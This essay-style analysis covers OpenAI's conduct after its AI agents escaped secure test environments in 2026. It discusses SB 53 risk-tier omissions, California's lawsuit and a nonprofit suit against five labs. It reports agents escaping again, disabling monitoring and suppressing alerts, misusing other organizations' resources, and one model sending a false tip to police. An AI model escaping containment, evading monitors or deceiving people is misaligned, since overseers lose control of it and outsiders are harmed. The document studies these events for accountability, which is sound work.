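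The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February, says the company has not published a tier for any model since. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) lists three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. No court or regulator has ruled on these allegations.

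The June release came before the attack and the September release came after it. The July release was too close to the attack to count as before or after, since OpenAI would have had little time to change its practice. The comparison therefore rests on two releases, and OpenAI apparently handled the same promise the same way both times. The September omission is more striking because OpenAI's agents had escaped by then, the company had stopped training to improve its controls, and one of the four missing assessments was for loss of control.

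OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that it published its findings in its safety reports and frameworks. It also said its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest cyber rating available, so despite the omission, it was not careless about every danger.

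The reply is weaker on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not cover. It also does not explain why the tiers are missing. OpenAI had introduced the governance framework as explaining how it met new laws, including California's, so it would be hard to argue now that the document doesn't count. Perhaps the company assigned tiers internally without publishing them, or reads its promise more loosely than the Midas Project does, as it did in February.

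Even if the Midas Project is right, the omission is a failure to publish, and OpenAI may have done much of the work that a tier is supposed to reflect. The omission reveals more than Anthropic's three-day delay, because it happened repeatedly and concerned the danger that had just materialized, but it reveals much less than an unmonitored training run.

The law gives OpenAI little financial reason to hurry, since fines for three violations would total at most $3 million. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used just to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If the allegation is correct and California does nothing, the missing tiers will be a clear case of tolerated noncompliance, since officials can read about them in the press.

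### Signs that the repairs were incomplete

The new controls did not end the escapes. On 26 September Fortune reported that, according to OpenAI, its agents had escaped a secure test environment again the previous weekend and the company was pausing training for a second time. Early in October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

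Both disclosures can support either side. They show that the August repairs still had gaps about a month after OpenAI had judged them strong enough to restart its large run. They also show that OpenAI stopped again and said so, which is a better response than NASA's to the foam strike of October 2002. Some of these events may have come to light only because OpenAI was now looking harder. A fair comparison would require the number of escapes it failed to notice before July, which nobody knows.

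### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares. It doesn't seek SB 53's fines. The claims below from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are allegations.

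Bonta claims that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions, and failed to follow its own internal policies. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also says the company "ignored or missed" signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. If employees saw the signs and let the work continue, this was something like the permit breach at Piper Alpha, which managers knew about and left alone. If they missed the signs, the fault was poor monitoring, which OpenAI has largely admitted.

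According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta treats the difference as concealment, and the public did have an interest in knowing. However, the larger figure came from OpenAI, and the company may have thought some of the incidents too minor to publish. Without dates for the incidents, the total is little help in judging whether conduct improved after July. If most of them happened before August, they show how lax the testing had been. If many happened later, either the new controls were failing or the new monitors were catching what the old ones had missed.

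Third, Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstruction. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew of. This would be the most damaging claim if a court accepted it, because under the reset view a frightened company would be expected to open up to its regulators, as utilities did when they let INPO's inspectors into their plants. But companies under investigation also resist subpoenas for ordinary legal reasons, including privilege and security, so OpenAI's response may have been routine caution.

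OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's list of its actions since July, which includes a detailed technical report, a separate independent report and notices to affected organizations. Pusateri also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified.

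The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control, the two defendants' penalties would total about $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer reached by a misleading statement. The more serious threats are the demands that OpenAI surrender profits from the alleged violations and obey court orders about how it develops models. Consent decrees forced the truck makers to clean up some of their engines but did not stop Cummins from cheating again.

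### The suit against five companies

Four days before California acted, four non-profit groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they ask a judge to stop the companies from developing their most advanced systems. They rely heavily on the companies' words, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

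The suit is weak evidence about compliance, since a company can predict disaster and still follow every rule that applies to it. Its account of other incidents is more useful. The groups cite press reports that OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health database, that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta blamed its own incident on a mistake by an outside testing company.

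These reports give some support to OpenAI's reply that the problem is common to the industry. They also count somewhat against the disposition view, because Anthropic has ranked first in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and its models still escaped. But nobody has published the number of incidents per test run at each company, so the rates at careful and careless companies could still differ greatly.

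The two November suits and the September one also put conflicting legal pressure on AI companies. One group of plaintiffs accuses the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, another accuses them of illegally failing to stop, and California accuses one company of going ahead without safeguards. A company that wanted to be cautious could cite the suit over the agreement to slow down as a reason to wait for legislation.

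### After five months

The pause at least shows that a company with a poor record can change its conduct. Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI had given up training time and accepted a permanent increase in computing use that it had not thought worthwhile in June. It did so before any court or regulator required it to, and while Astra, its most capable model, was awaiting release.

The changes were concentrated where the danger had appeared. OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring, as NASA redesigned the joint, but apparently did not change how it handled a written promise to publish risk tiers. One company and one promise cannot establish a pattern, and the dispute over the promise remains unresolved. But OpenAI's record from early 2026 would have been a fairly good guide to its disclosure under SB 53 and a poor guide to its conduct on the pause.

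It is too early to say whether this is a reset, because a reset has to last. The same company's controls had failed again by late September, and in other industries safety problems have developed years after a major accident. NASA flew safely for years after *Challenger* while it grew used to foam strikes, and the hole at Davis-Besse opened more than two decades after Three Mile Island. There is also little evidence from the other companies. Their heads endorsed a slowdown and some of them signed an accord, but a company could do both without changing its practices.

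The erosion view is the hardest to test with these events, because a test would require a similar AI company that had faced strict enforcement in its early years, and none exists. OpenAI's monitoring may have been thin for months because the company had grown comfortable when nothing went wrong, or because it had underestimated its models from the start. Internal records from before July could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether anyone had proposed wider monitoring and what happened to the proposal. California has asked for records, and a trial might reveal some of them.
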